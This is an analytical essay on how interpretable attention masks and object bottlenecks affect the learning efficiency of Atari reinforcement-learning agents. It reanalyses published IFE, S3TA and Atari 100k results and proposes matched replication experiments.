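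The printed headings also imply very implausible scores. If the baseline's median were 922.43%, at least 29 of the 57 games would have scores that high, totaling 26,750 percentage points or more. But a mean of 139.75% gives a total of only 7,966 across all 57 games, so the other 28 would have to average −671% or lower. Random play scores 0%, and in many games an agent can hardly do worse than that.

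The swap is still an inference, since the paper doesn't correct the headings. It seems to affect only these four rows, because the headings are right where the same table compares the IFE with S3TA on six games. The per-game scores that Mott and colleagues published for S3TA give a mean of 1,796.8% and a median of 1,513.9% on those games, and Pham and Cangelosi list 1,796.6% and 1,513.4% under the matching headings. Below, "mean" refers to the larger number in each of the four rows and "median" to the smaller.

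### What the differences support

| Comparison | Change in mean | Change in median |
|---|---|---|
| HUE alone against baseline | −2.8% | −4.5% |
| HUE alone against CNN with attention | −6.2% | −8.5% |
| CNN with attention against baseline | +3.6% | +4.5% |
| IFE against baseline | +2.4% | +12.5% |
| IFE against CNN with attention | −1.2% | +7.7% |
| IFE against HUE alone | +5.4% | +17.7% |

The full IFE scored higher than the baseline on both averages, so the results show no sign of a large average loss from the bottleneck. Comparing the IFE with the CNN with attention best isolates the effect of overlapping convolutions, because both have a mask and the later convolutional layers. In that comparison, the IFE scored higher on one average and lower on the other. Pham and Cangelosi expected non-overlapping convolutions to make learning less efficient, but their averages neither confirm this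 nor rule it out when the later layers are present.

The HUE alone came last on both averages, as they had predicted. This is the most consistent pattern in the table, but the missing later layers or luck could explain it. If all four versions were equally good, the chance of the HUE alone coming last on both averages would be between 1 in 16 (if the two averages were unrelated) and 1 in 4 (if they always agreed).

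The baseline may differ from the IFE in more than the bottleneck. Pham and Cangelosi's text doesn't describe the baseline's layers. Their diagram of the IFE shows a final pooling layer that produces an 8 by 8 grid, whereas Schmidt and Schmied's network pools to 6 by 6. If the baseline kept the 6 by 6 pooling, the two agents also passed different amounts of information to their fully connected layers.

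### How easily chance could produce these gaps

Pham and Cangelosi don't report the number of seeds or any uncertainty intervals, so the uncertainty has to be estimated from other studies. The mean depends heavily on a few games. In S3TA's published results, seven games (Asterix, Phoenix, Demon Attack, Star Gunner, Assault, Atlantis and Gopher) account for 54% of the total score over 57 games. The IFE's mean is 21.93 points higher than the baseline's, or 1,250 points summed over all the games, and a single game can account for a difference that large. On Phoenix alone, S3TA and Mott and colleagues' feedforward agent differ by 2,146 points.

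Suppose that every game's score varies between runs by the same share c of its average. With N runs per game, the 95% margin of error for the percentage difference between two versions' means is about

1.96 · √2 · c · √(Σ w_g²) / √N,

where w_g is the share of the total score that comes from game g. If the IFE's total is divided among the games roughly as S3TA's is, the seven games above already bring Σ w_g² to 0.043. The table gives the resulting margins, which are slightly too small because they leave out the other 50 games.

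| Noise between runs (c) | One run per game | Three runs per game |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 3% |
| 25% | 14% | 8% |

The IFE's 2.4% lead over the baseline is within the margin in all four cases. The 6.2% gap between the HUE alone and the CNN with attention would clearly exceed the margin only with low noise and three runs.

The median is sensitive in a different way, because with 57 games it is the score of the game in 29th place. If the baseline scored 139.75% on that game and 157.21% on the next one up, a single game moving from the lower half to the upper half would produce the entire 12.5% gain. The mean and median aren't enough to tell whether this happened or to calculate an IQM.

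Snapshot selection also affects the results. Saving twice as many snapshots raised Schmidt and Schmied's apparent performance by about 10%. Of the eight changes in the table that involve the baseline or compare the two complete masked agents, only one, at 12.5%, is larger. Using the same selection rule for every version would cancel part of this effect, but Pham and Cangelosi don't say which rule they used.

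Another reason for caution is that two sets of results for nearly the same agent differ by more than any two versions in Pham and Cangelosi's table. Their baseline had a 21% lower mean score and a 32% lower median after 50 million frames than Schmidt and Schmied's agent had after 10 million. The additional games don't explain the lower mean, because the baseline's scores add up to about 52,600 points over 57 games, while Schmidt and Schmied's add up to about 62,200 over 53. The cause could be a different way of choosing snapshots, different human reference scores or a change in the code.

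### Final scores and repeated runs

Even exact averages would not measure sample efficiency here, because they are taken after a single amount of training. Converting a gap in score into a number of frames also requires the slope of the learning curve at that point. If the baseline's score is still rising by 1% per million frames near the end of training, the HUE's 2.8% deficit in the mean amounts to about 3 million frames, but at 0.1% per million frames it amounts to 28 million.

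Pham and Cangelosi repeated some games, such as Tennis and Montezuma's Revenge, because the agent got stuck. They don't say whether every version got the same number of attempts at these games, or which attempts they included in the averages.

Repeating Montezuma's Revenge probably made little difference, since agents of this kind score close to zero there. Repeating Tennis could have mattered more. With the usual reference scores of −23.8 for random play and −8.3 for the human, an agent that does nothing and ends with a score of zero gets 154%, just below the IFE's median of 157.21%. An agent that wins every point gets 308%. One successful repeat could therefore move Tennis from just below the middle of the ranking to well above it, while adding less than 3 points to the mean.

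### The six-game comparison with S3TA

Pham and Cangelosi also compared the IFE with S3TA on Pong, Space Invaders, Boxing, Ms. Pacman, Defender and Breakout. The IFE's mean was 1,969.82%, 9.6% above S3TA's, and its median was 1,549.71%, 2.4% above S3TA's. They say they used only six games because S3TA's code is not public and training it for 200 million frames takes too much computation.

That would be a good reason for not retraining S3TA, but Pham and Cangelosi evidently didn't retrain it, since the S3TA figures match the published scores to within half a percentage point. Published scores were available for nearly all the games on which they had trained the IFE. Over 57 games, S3TA scores higher than the IFE, with a mean of 1,649.0% against 944.36% and a median of 407.1% against 157.21%, whereas the IFE scored higher on the six games.

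S3TA trained for much longer than the IFE, so the 57-game figures don't show that the IFE learns more slowly. It isn't clear how much longer. Pham and Cangelosi say S3TA trained for 200 million frames, four times the IFE's 50 million. Mott and colleagues report training two weaker versions of S3TA for 2 billion steps or frames (they use both terms), and they compare those versions directly with S3TA. If S3TA had the same budget, and the unit is frames, it trained 40 times as long as the IFE. A fairer comparison would use S3TA's scores at 50 million frames, read from the learning curves that Mott and colleagues plotted for 55 games.

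The six-game result may also depend on the human reference score for Boxing. Mott and colleagues' feedforward agent scored 832.5%, exactly what a perfect 100 points gives with a human score of 12.1 and a random score of 0.1. Schmidt and Schmied use a human score of 4.3, which turns the same 100 points into 2,379%. Pham and Cangelosi built on Schmidt and Schmied's agent and don't say which reference they used. If they used 4.3 for the IFE, they compared scores on two scales. S3TA's 743.6% corresponds to about 89 points, and converting them with the lower reference changes the comparison.

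| Agent | Mean, six games | Median, six games |
|---|---|---|
| S3TA, as published | 1,796.6% | 1,513.4% |
| Full IFE | 1,969.8% | 1,549.7% |
| S3TA, with a Boxing reference of 4.3 | 2,026.9% | 2,204.4% |

If the scores were put on a common scale using the lower reference, S3TA would lead on both averages. If Pham and Cangelosi used 12.1, the published comparison stands. A table of the reference scores they used would settle the question.

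The choice of games and settings probably helped S3TA a little. Mott and colleagues selected its settings on six games, two of which, Boxing and Ms. Pacman, are also in this comparison. Still, the results on the six games and on the 57 don't show which of the two bottlenecks learns faster. Pham and Cangelosi acknowledge that they did not thoroughly compare their method's data efficiency with S3TA's.

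### Masks judged by eye

The other half of the claim is that the IFE's masks are easier to read. Pham and Cangelosi note that no standard benchmark for interpretability exists and say they can "intuitively claim" clear and accurate masks on every game. They judged the masks by looking at them and did not ask other people to interpret them or predict the agent's actions.

Their examples suggest that the masks are sharper than S3TA's, but they are weaker evidence about why S3TA's maps look random on some games. *pay attention to windows*, the study's project page, lists Boxing, Ice Hockey, Chopper Command and Crazy Climber as games where S3TA plays well but has unreadable maps. However, S3TA scored only 12.3% on Chopper Command, and even an accurately drawn map may be meaningless if the agent has barely learned the game.

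Pham and Cangelosi report that the IFE's masks were clear on all 57 games "regardless of the scoring performance". A mask that is just as clear when the agent plays badly may be highlighting whatever is visually prominent, whether or not the policy uses it. When they ran an agent trained on Krull in Hero, and vice versa, the mask still highlighted objects in the unfamiliar game. They take this as a sign that the encoder transferred some of its knowledge, but it could also mean that the scoring layers respond to any small object that contrasts with its background. Comparing the masks with those of an untrained network would help separate these two explanations, and moving the highlighted objects would show whether the policy depends on them.

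Agents that got stuck produced blurred masks, because a static screen gave them nothing new to learn from. Repeating their runs may therefore have removed some of the least readable masks along with the lowest scores.

Pham and Cangelosi also put the IFE into A3C-LSTM, an actor-critic agent that has memory and receives one frame at a time. They show similar-looking masks on several games but report no scores, so this test provides no evidence about learning efficiency.

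### The smallest re-run that would settle it

Per-game results would answer many of these questions without any new training. Pham and Cangelosi refer readers to the project page for detailed performance and learning curves. The text of the page describes videos of all 57 games and repeats four of S3TA's published scores, but it gives no per-game scores for the four versions and mentions no learning curves. According to the page, the software version they used led them to replace Surround, one of the usual 57 games, with Pooyan. The paper doesn't give the human score used to normalize Pooyan. There does not seem to be an independent replication.

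If the original logs still exist, the easiest step would be to publish the score of every run. Even with one run per game, the average of the 57 percentage changes would have a margin of error of about 4% if the noise between runs is 10%, and about 9% if it is 25%. Readers could also check whether the higher median came from many games or from one, and whether the IFE collapsed on any game.

Without the logs, the smallest adequate experiment compares two agents, the baseline and the full IFE, with the same later layers and the same scoring rule. Each agent needs ten runs on each of the 57 games, about the minimum for reliable intervals, with learning curves up to 50 million frames. With noise of 25%, the 90% interval for the average percentage change would extend about 2.4 points either way, so a measured loss of 2% would rule out an average loss of 5%. Any game on which the IFE appears to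 lose more than a quarter of its score should get another 20 runs per agent.

This comes to 1,140 runs. At Schmidt and Schmied's speed, 50 million frames take 37.5 hours, so the experiment would need 42,750 hours on one graphics card, or nearly five years. Stopping at 10 million frames would cut this to just under a year and still show whether the IFE slows early learning, but it would not test the published 50-million-frame result.

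Newer agents run much faster. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2025) adds six improvements to Rainbow and reports training on 200 million frames within 12 hours on a high-end desktop PC. At that speed, 50 million frames take 3 hours and all 1,140 runs take about 143 days on one machine, if the IFE doesn't slow the computation. The result would apply to the newer agent, so it would not strictly replicate the original, but researchers are more likely to use a current agent. Finding out whether the mask or the missing overlap causes any loss requires the full 2×2 ablation, which doubles the number of runs.

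## What training on little data shows about the cost

Pham and Cangelosi's averages describe agents that had already played for 50 million frames. A bottleneck might lower the score at that stage but raise it earlier in training, or the reverse, so researchers also need to measure its effect after little training. The standard test is Atari 100k, which allows 100,000 steps (400,000 frames), or about two hours of play, on each of 26 games. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, the professional tester who set the human scores had roughly the same practice time beforehand.

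Researchers often call an agent data-efficient even when it trains for much longer than the two hours of play in Atari 100k. Schmidt and Schmied use the term in the title of their Rainbow paper, but their agent trained for 10 million frames, 25 times the Atari 100k budget. SCoBots trained for 50 times that budget, the OCCAM agents of Blüml and colleagues for 100 times, and the IFE for 125 times. Final scores after that much training don't show how a bottleneck affects learning in the first two hours.

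### How agents learn a game in two hours

In 2023, Schwarzer and colleagues' agent, BBF, reached an IQM above 100% on the 26 games. It learns more from each frame by updating its network eight times per step, whereas DQN updates once every four steps. Over 100,000 steps, BBF makes 800,000 updates instead of 25,000. Updating this often on so little data can overfit the network to its early experience. To prevent this, BBF regularly resets its last layers and moves its convolutional weights halfway towards new random values. Its network also has 15 layers and is four times the usual width. A second training signal comes from the images instead of the score, and removing it lowered performance substantially.

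Many newer agents use a world model, a network that learns to predict what the game will do next. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) explains that this helps because the agent learns the model from real experience, then practises inside it without using any more frames. In *From Observations to Events*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several such agents over five runs per game.

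| Agent | Mean | Median | IQM | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 115.0% | 57.5% | 52.1% | 10 |
| DIAMOND | 145.9% | 37.3% | 64.1% | 11 |
| Simulus | 160.9% | 73.7% | 91.3% | 12 |
| EASimulus | 181.8% | 77.3% | 100.4% | 12 |

EASimulus is their own agent, and they describe it as the first with a world model to reach a superhuman IQM. Schwarzer and colleagues credit an older world-model agent, EfficientZero, with human-level performance. The two accounts are compatible only if the claim about EASimulus excludes agents that, like EfficientZero, search ahead before each move. Peng and colleagues' comparison does exclude such agents. The table also omits BBF, so it doesn't establish which agent holds the record. The best agents have an IQM around human level, but EASimulus scores below the human on 14 of the 26 games.

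EASimulus differs from Simulus in that it also predicts "events", the pixels that are about to change markedly. A program computes the correct events from the frames, so nobody has to label them. A person could read the predicted events as a map of where the model predicts movement, but the policy doesn't act on them, so predicting them is a side task and not a bottleneck. Adding this task raised the mean by 13% and the IQM by 10%, although Breakout alone accounted for about half of the rise in the mean. A readable prediction can therefore speed up learning without restricting the policy's input.

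### Why the cost can change with the budget

A constraint that is correct from the start, such as an accurate object list, helps most when data are scarce, because an agent with enough experience would find the objects anyway. But the constraint also discards information, which limits the score the agent can reach with enough training. A mask that the agent must learn from reward may instead do the most harm early in training and little harm later.

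A simple formula can represent these effects:

score after n frames = C · (1 − exp(−(n − d) / K)),

where C is the ceiling, d is a delay during which the agent scores nothing, and K sets the speed. After the delay, the agent covers 63% of the distance to its ceiling in K frames. Suppose the plain agent has a ceiling of 100%, no delay and K = 10 million. A fixed constraint halves K to 5 million but lowers the ceiling to 80%. A learned mask keeps the ceiling at 100% and lowers K to 8 million, but only after a delay of 1 million frames.

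| Frames | Plain agent | Fixed constraint | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 3.9% | 6.2% | 0% |
| 2 million | 18.1% | 26.4% | 11.8% |
| 10 million | 63.2% | 69.2% | 67.5% |
| 20 million | 86.5% | 78.5% | 90.7% |
| 50 million | 99.3% | 80.0% | 99.8% |

The fixed constraint raises the score by 57% on Atari 100k but lowers it by 19% at 50 million frames. Its learning curve crosses below the plain agent's at 13.9 million frames. The learned mask's curve crosses in the opposite direction at 5 million frames, so the mask looks useless on Atari 100k but does not appear to lower the score at 50 million.

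A single summary of the whole run would hide the fact that the learning curves cross. Averaged over 50 million frames, the plain agent scores 8 points higher than the agent with the fixed constraint, even though it is behind for more than a quarter of the run. The relative number of frames the agents need also depends on the target score. The constrained agent needs 37% fewer frames to reach a score of 5%, the same number to reach 75% and 40% more to reach 79%, and it never reaches 81%.

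These curves are invented, but one setting is known to involve the same trade-off. Many agents add up the rewards of the next n steps and estimate the rest. According to theoretical work that Schwarzer and colleagues cite, a large n makes learning converge faster but to a less accurate result. BBF therefore gradually lowers n from 10 to 3 after each reset, which worked much better than keeping n fixed at either value. A designer could similarly relax a bottleneck by lowering the mask strength s during training, but the finished agent would be less readable.

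The number of updates matters as well as the number of frames. A mask that needs 200,000 updates to become useful would take 800,000 steps at DQN's update rate, eight times the Atari 100k limit, but only 25,000 steps at BBF's. But BBF resets its network every 40,000 updates. If those resets include the layers that score the mask, the agent has to relearn part of the mask every 5,000 steps. The same mask could be slow to learn in one agent and fast in another for reasons unrelated to readability.

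### Object features help, but readable masks do not

Zhang, Jelley and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, ran the experiment closest to a matched test on Atari 100k. For each game, they outlined two to four kinds of object by hand in six frames. A frozen segmentation network, pretrained on natural images, then found those objects in every later frame. It described each object with a vector of 2,048 numbers if the network was Cutie, or 256 if it was SAM2. A world model received these vectors and a small image of the whole screen. In another version, it received the objects' outlines as masks.

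They added object information to two world models, DreamerV3 and STORM, and ran both models without it as baselines. All versions used the same lightweight settings and five runs per game. The last two columns separate the 13 games where the segmentation network could reliably find every relevant object from the 13 where it could not.

| Agent | Mean | Median | Mean, objects found | Mean, objects missed |
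|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 106.6% | 33.2% | 144.0% | 69.2% |
| DreamerV3 with Cutie vectors | 119.4% | 42.6% | 160.8% | 78.0% |
| STORM | 114.2% | 42.5% | 147.7% | 80.8% |
| STORM with masks | 107.2% | 35.5% | 142.4% | 72.0% |
| STORM with SAM2 vectors | 124.6% | 35.0% | 175.9% | 73.3% |
| STORM with Cutie vectors | 134.8% | 43.8% | 186.2% | 83.4% |

The Cutie vectors raised STORM's mean by 18%, but more than half of that gain came from one game, Krull. Without Krull, the SAM2 vectors would have lowered the mean. Counting the games that improved is less sensitive to such outliers. STORM scored higher with Cutie vectors on 18 games, lower on 7 and the same on Freeway, where every version scored zero. If the vectors made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The gain is therefore probably real, though the median rose by only 1.3 points.

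With masks, the readable version, STORM's mean fell by 6% and its median by 16%. But it did better with masks in 12 games, worse in 12 and the same in 2, which doesn't suggest a consistent loss. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower averages to the masks' low resolution and the difficulty of predicting how noisy masks will change. World models usually shrink the screen to 64 by 64 pixels, as *JEDI* (2026) does. An object 2 pixels wide on the original 160-pixel-wide screen is then less than one pixel wide, so its mask can easily vanish.

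A viewer knows which object each Cutie vector belongs to but can't interpret the 2,048 numbers. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate network to redraw the Boxing screen from the two boxers' vectors, and the drawings showed the boxers' positions and postures. The vectors therefore carry a lot of information that the agent can use but a person can't read. Most versions of the agent also kept the image of the whole screen, because the vectors describe walls and passages poorly, so the vectors were an addition to the ordinary input and not a bottleneck. Zhang and colleagues ran some tests on Boxing and Pong with the vectors alone, but these don't measure the loss in learning efficiency across all 26 games.

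The gain may also be specific to world models. STORM learns its features by reconstructing the screen, which is mostly background, so it can reconstruct the screen well even if it misses a small ball. The object vectors correct that weakness. Rainbow doesn't reconstruct the screen, so it might gain less from them.

This experiment also shows why the baseline has to come from the same code. With the same Atari 100k budget, DreamerV3 scored 106.6% here, 115.0% in Peng and colleagues' table and 128.2% in its original paper. The Cutie vectors raised DreamerV3's mean by 12% over the matched baseline, but would seem to lower it by 7% if compared with the original published score. STORM's baseline seems more reliable, since *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) also reports 114.2% after running STORM's official code.

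### Data that the 100,000 steps leave out

The 100,000 steps don't include the outlines or the images that trained the segmentation network, and the baselines had neither. The outlines took little work, since 77 kinds of object in six frames each make at most 462 outlines for all 26 games. The segmentation network needed far more data, but one copy can be used for every game. Computing time also rose, from 3.7 hours of training to 6.3 with three objects.

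Outside data matter more as the budget shrinks. The detector in the earlier worked example used 4 million frames, which would be 8% of a 50-million-frame run but is ten times the entire Atari 100k budget. Outside data can also be photographs instead of game frames. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Adaptively Pretrained Visual Encoder*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on photographs, froze its first three layers and used it to learn Atari games. Their encoder isn't a readable bottleneck, but their method raises the same accounting problem, because an agent can stay within 100,000 steps while relying on many images that the step count leaves out.

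Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026) tested a stricter object bottleneck in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, though on two simulated robot tasks instead of Atari. Their agent, ObjectZero, passes everything it sees through "slots", a set of vectors that each describe one object. Attention maps show which part of the image each slot covers. They compared ObjectZero with EfficientZero V2, a successor to EfficientZero, which had an ordinary convolutional encoder and nearly the same settings. Over three runs per task, the two agents learned at about the same speed.

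That result suggests that slots neither slowed nor sped up learning much, but the bottleneck wasn't the only difference. ObjectZero also replaced the convolutional networks that predict the next state with networks that model relations between objects. Its slot encoder also learned beforehand from images that a random policy collected, and ObjectZero would look slower if the learning curves included those images.

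### An interpretable Q-network after 10 million frames

Annasamy and Sycara (2019), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, placed their bottleneck after the encoder. Their agent, i-DQN, turns the screen into a list of 256 numbers, h. Each action a has a set of learned lists of the same length, called keys, and each key kᵢ has a fixed value vᵢ between −25 and 25. The agent compares h with the keys and averages their values:

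wᵢ = exp(h · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(h · kⱼ) and Q(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ · vᵢ.

A key thus stands for situations in which the agent expects a certain return from a certain action. To let people read the keys, Annasamy and Sycara trained a decoder that turns h back into a screen image and used it to draw each key. Q is an average of fixed values, so it can never exceed 25, however good the agent's prospects are.

Over three runs per game, they compared i-DQN with their own version of Double DQN, a DQN variant that corrects overestimated values. The last column gives published Double DQN scores after 200 million frames.

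| Game | Double DQN, 10 million | i-DQN, 10 million | Double DQN, 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,533 | 2,381 | 3,748 |
| Freeway | 22.5 | 28.8 | 33.3 |
| Frostbite | 754 | 3,968 | 1,683 |
| Gravitar | 280 | 517 | 412 |
| Ms. Pacman | 2,251 | 6,132 | 2,711 |
| Q\*bert | 10,227 | 19,138 | 15,089 |
| Space Invaders | 563 | 979 | 2,526 |
| Venture | 71 | 985 | 98 |

After 10 million frames, i-DQN was ahead of Double DQN on all eight games, and on five it had already passed the score Double DQN reached after 200 million. However, Double DQN explored by making random moves, while i-DQN favoured actions whose value was uncertain, and seven of the eight games are known to be hard to explore. The decoder also gave i-DQN an extra training signal. Isolating the effect of the keys would require a baseline with the same exploration rule and decoder but no keys. Annasamy and Sycara did not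 train i-DQN for 200 million frames, so it is unknown whether its early lead would have lasted.

The keys were only weakly readable. On Ms. Pacman, the researchers chose actions by comparing the screen with the drawings of the keys, and these matched the agent's own choices at most 31% of the time, compared with 11% for random choice among nine actions. The agent used no pretraining data, but it took about twice as long to train as Double DQN.

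### Whether rankings carry over to larger budgets

Measuring how much a bottleneck slows learning takes little compute on Atari 100k, but the result may not hold for longer training, because bottlenecks usually have small effects and small differences between agents can fade. Schwarzer and colleagues extended the training of three agents to 1 million steps. At 100,000 steps, SR-SPR led SPR, the older agent on which it is based. By 1 million steps, the lead had faded because both agents had stopped improving much. BBF had a larger lead over both, and it stayed ahead throughout.

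Two sets of published scores allow a rougher check on the effect of a 25-fold increase in training steps. *NASDAQ* (2026) lists scores for an enhanced Rainbow and for DreamerV3 after 100,000 steps, and *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) lists scores for Rainbow and DreamerV3 after 2.5 million. The table shows the first six Atari 100k games in alphabetical order.

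| Game | Rainbow, 100,000 | DreamerV3, 100,000 | Rainbow, 2.5 million | DreamerV3, 2.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 728 | 1,118 | 1,220 | 4,838 |
| Amidar | 223 | 97 | 301 | 470 |
| Assault | 695 | 683 | 1,430 | 3,518 |
| Asterix | 924 | 1,062 | 2,699 | 7,319 |
| Bank Heist | 63 | 398 | 895 | 801 |
| Battle Zone | 12,422 | 20,300 | 20,209 | 22,599 |

The order of DreamerV3 and Rainbow reverses between the early and later comparisons on three of the six games, but only the reversal on Amidar is clear. On Assault, the early difference is well within Rainbow's uncertainty interval, and on Bank Heist, the later difference is within DreamerV3's. The two comparisons also use different versions of Rainbow. The size of the gap also changes on games where the order holds. DreamerV3's lead grows from 54% to nearly 300% on Alien and shrinks from 63% to 12% on Battle Zone.

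Good hyperparameters for one data budget mostly don't carry over to another. If a researcher tunes the agents with and without the bottleneck at one budget and tests them at another, the gap in learning efficiency between them may change because of the hyperparameters.

Zhang and colleagues compared the agent STORM with and without object vectors at two training budgets, but only on one opponent in Hollow Knight, a more modern game than Atari's. After 100,000 steps, STORM earned 8.9 points with the screen alone and 15.7 with the vectors. After 400,000 steps, it earned 25.3 and 35.0. The vectors' advantage grew from 6.8 to 9.7 points but shrank from 76% to 38% of the screen-only score. Because points and percentages show opposite trends, a researcher has to choose between them in advance.

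### A matched test on Atari 100k

None of these experiments isolates how much a readable bottleneck reduces learning efficiency on Atari 100k. The Cutie vectors aren't readable, and the agent still has access to the screen. The mask version uses a pretrained network that the baseline lacks, ObjectZero was not tested on Atari, and i-DQN used its own exploration method.

BBF would be a good basis for such a test, because its code is public and it learns well at this budget. At two updates per step instead of eight, 100,000 steps should take about 2.5 hours on half of an A100 graphics card. The researcher would train three agents:

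1. The plain agent.
2. The same agent with a learned softmax mask, scaled to an average weight of 1.
3. The same agent with a frozen mask network, taken from a finished run of the second agent.

The third agent, which uses a frozen mask, helps distinguish two possible causes of slow early learning. If the learned mask slows early learning but the frozen one does not, the agent loses time because it has to learn the mask. If both slow it, the mask itself hides or distorts something useful. The frame count should include the frames used to train the frozen mask, even though this agent is only a diagnostic tool.

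The researcher also needs to decide whether BBF's resets should include the layers that score the mask. At two updates per step, BBF resets every 20,000 steps, so a 100,000-step run includes several resets. The researcher could run a small pilot with and without resetting these layers, then settle on the better option before the main runs.

Each agent would play all 26 games ten times with sticky actions, which did not significantly harm BBF's performance. The first two agents should continue to 1 million steps, with scores recorded at 50,000, 100,000, 300,000 and 1 million. To show that the cost changes with the budget, it isn't enough for the difference to be significant at one budget and not at another. The researcher needs an interval for the change itself,

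cost(1 million steps) − cost(100,000 steps),

which comes from drawing whole learning curves in the bootstrap.

Scores should appear both in points and as percentages of the plain agent's score, because agents score very low on many games with this little data. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, STORM was at or below 10% of human level on 8 of the 26 games. On those games, even a bottleneck that prevented all learning could lower the score by at most 10 points.

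Training the first two agents for 1 million steps would take about 270 days on one A100, and training the third for 100,000 steps would add two weeks. Training all three for only 100,000 steps would take about 40 days but would leave out the comparison between training lengths. Even 1 million steps is only 4 million frames, less than a tenth of the IFE's training, so the experiment could still miss a ceiling that appears late. Schwarzer and colleagues also found the Atari games outside the 26 significantly harder, and a bottleneck may reduce learning efficiency by a different amount on those games.
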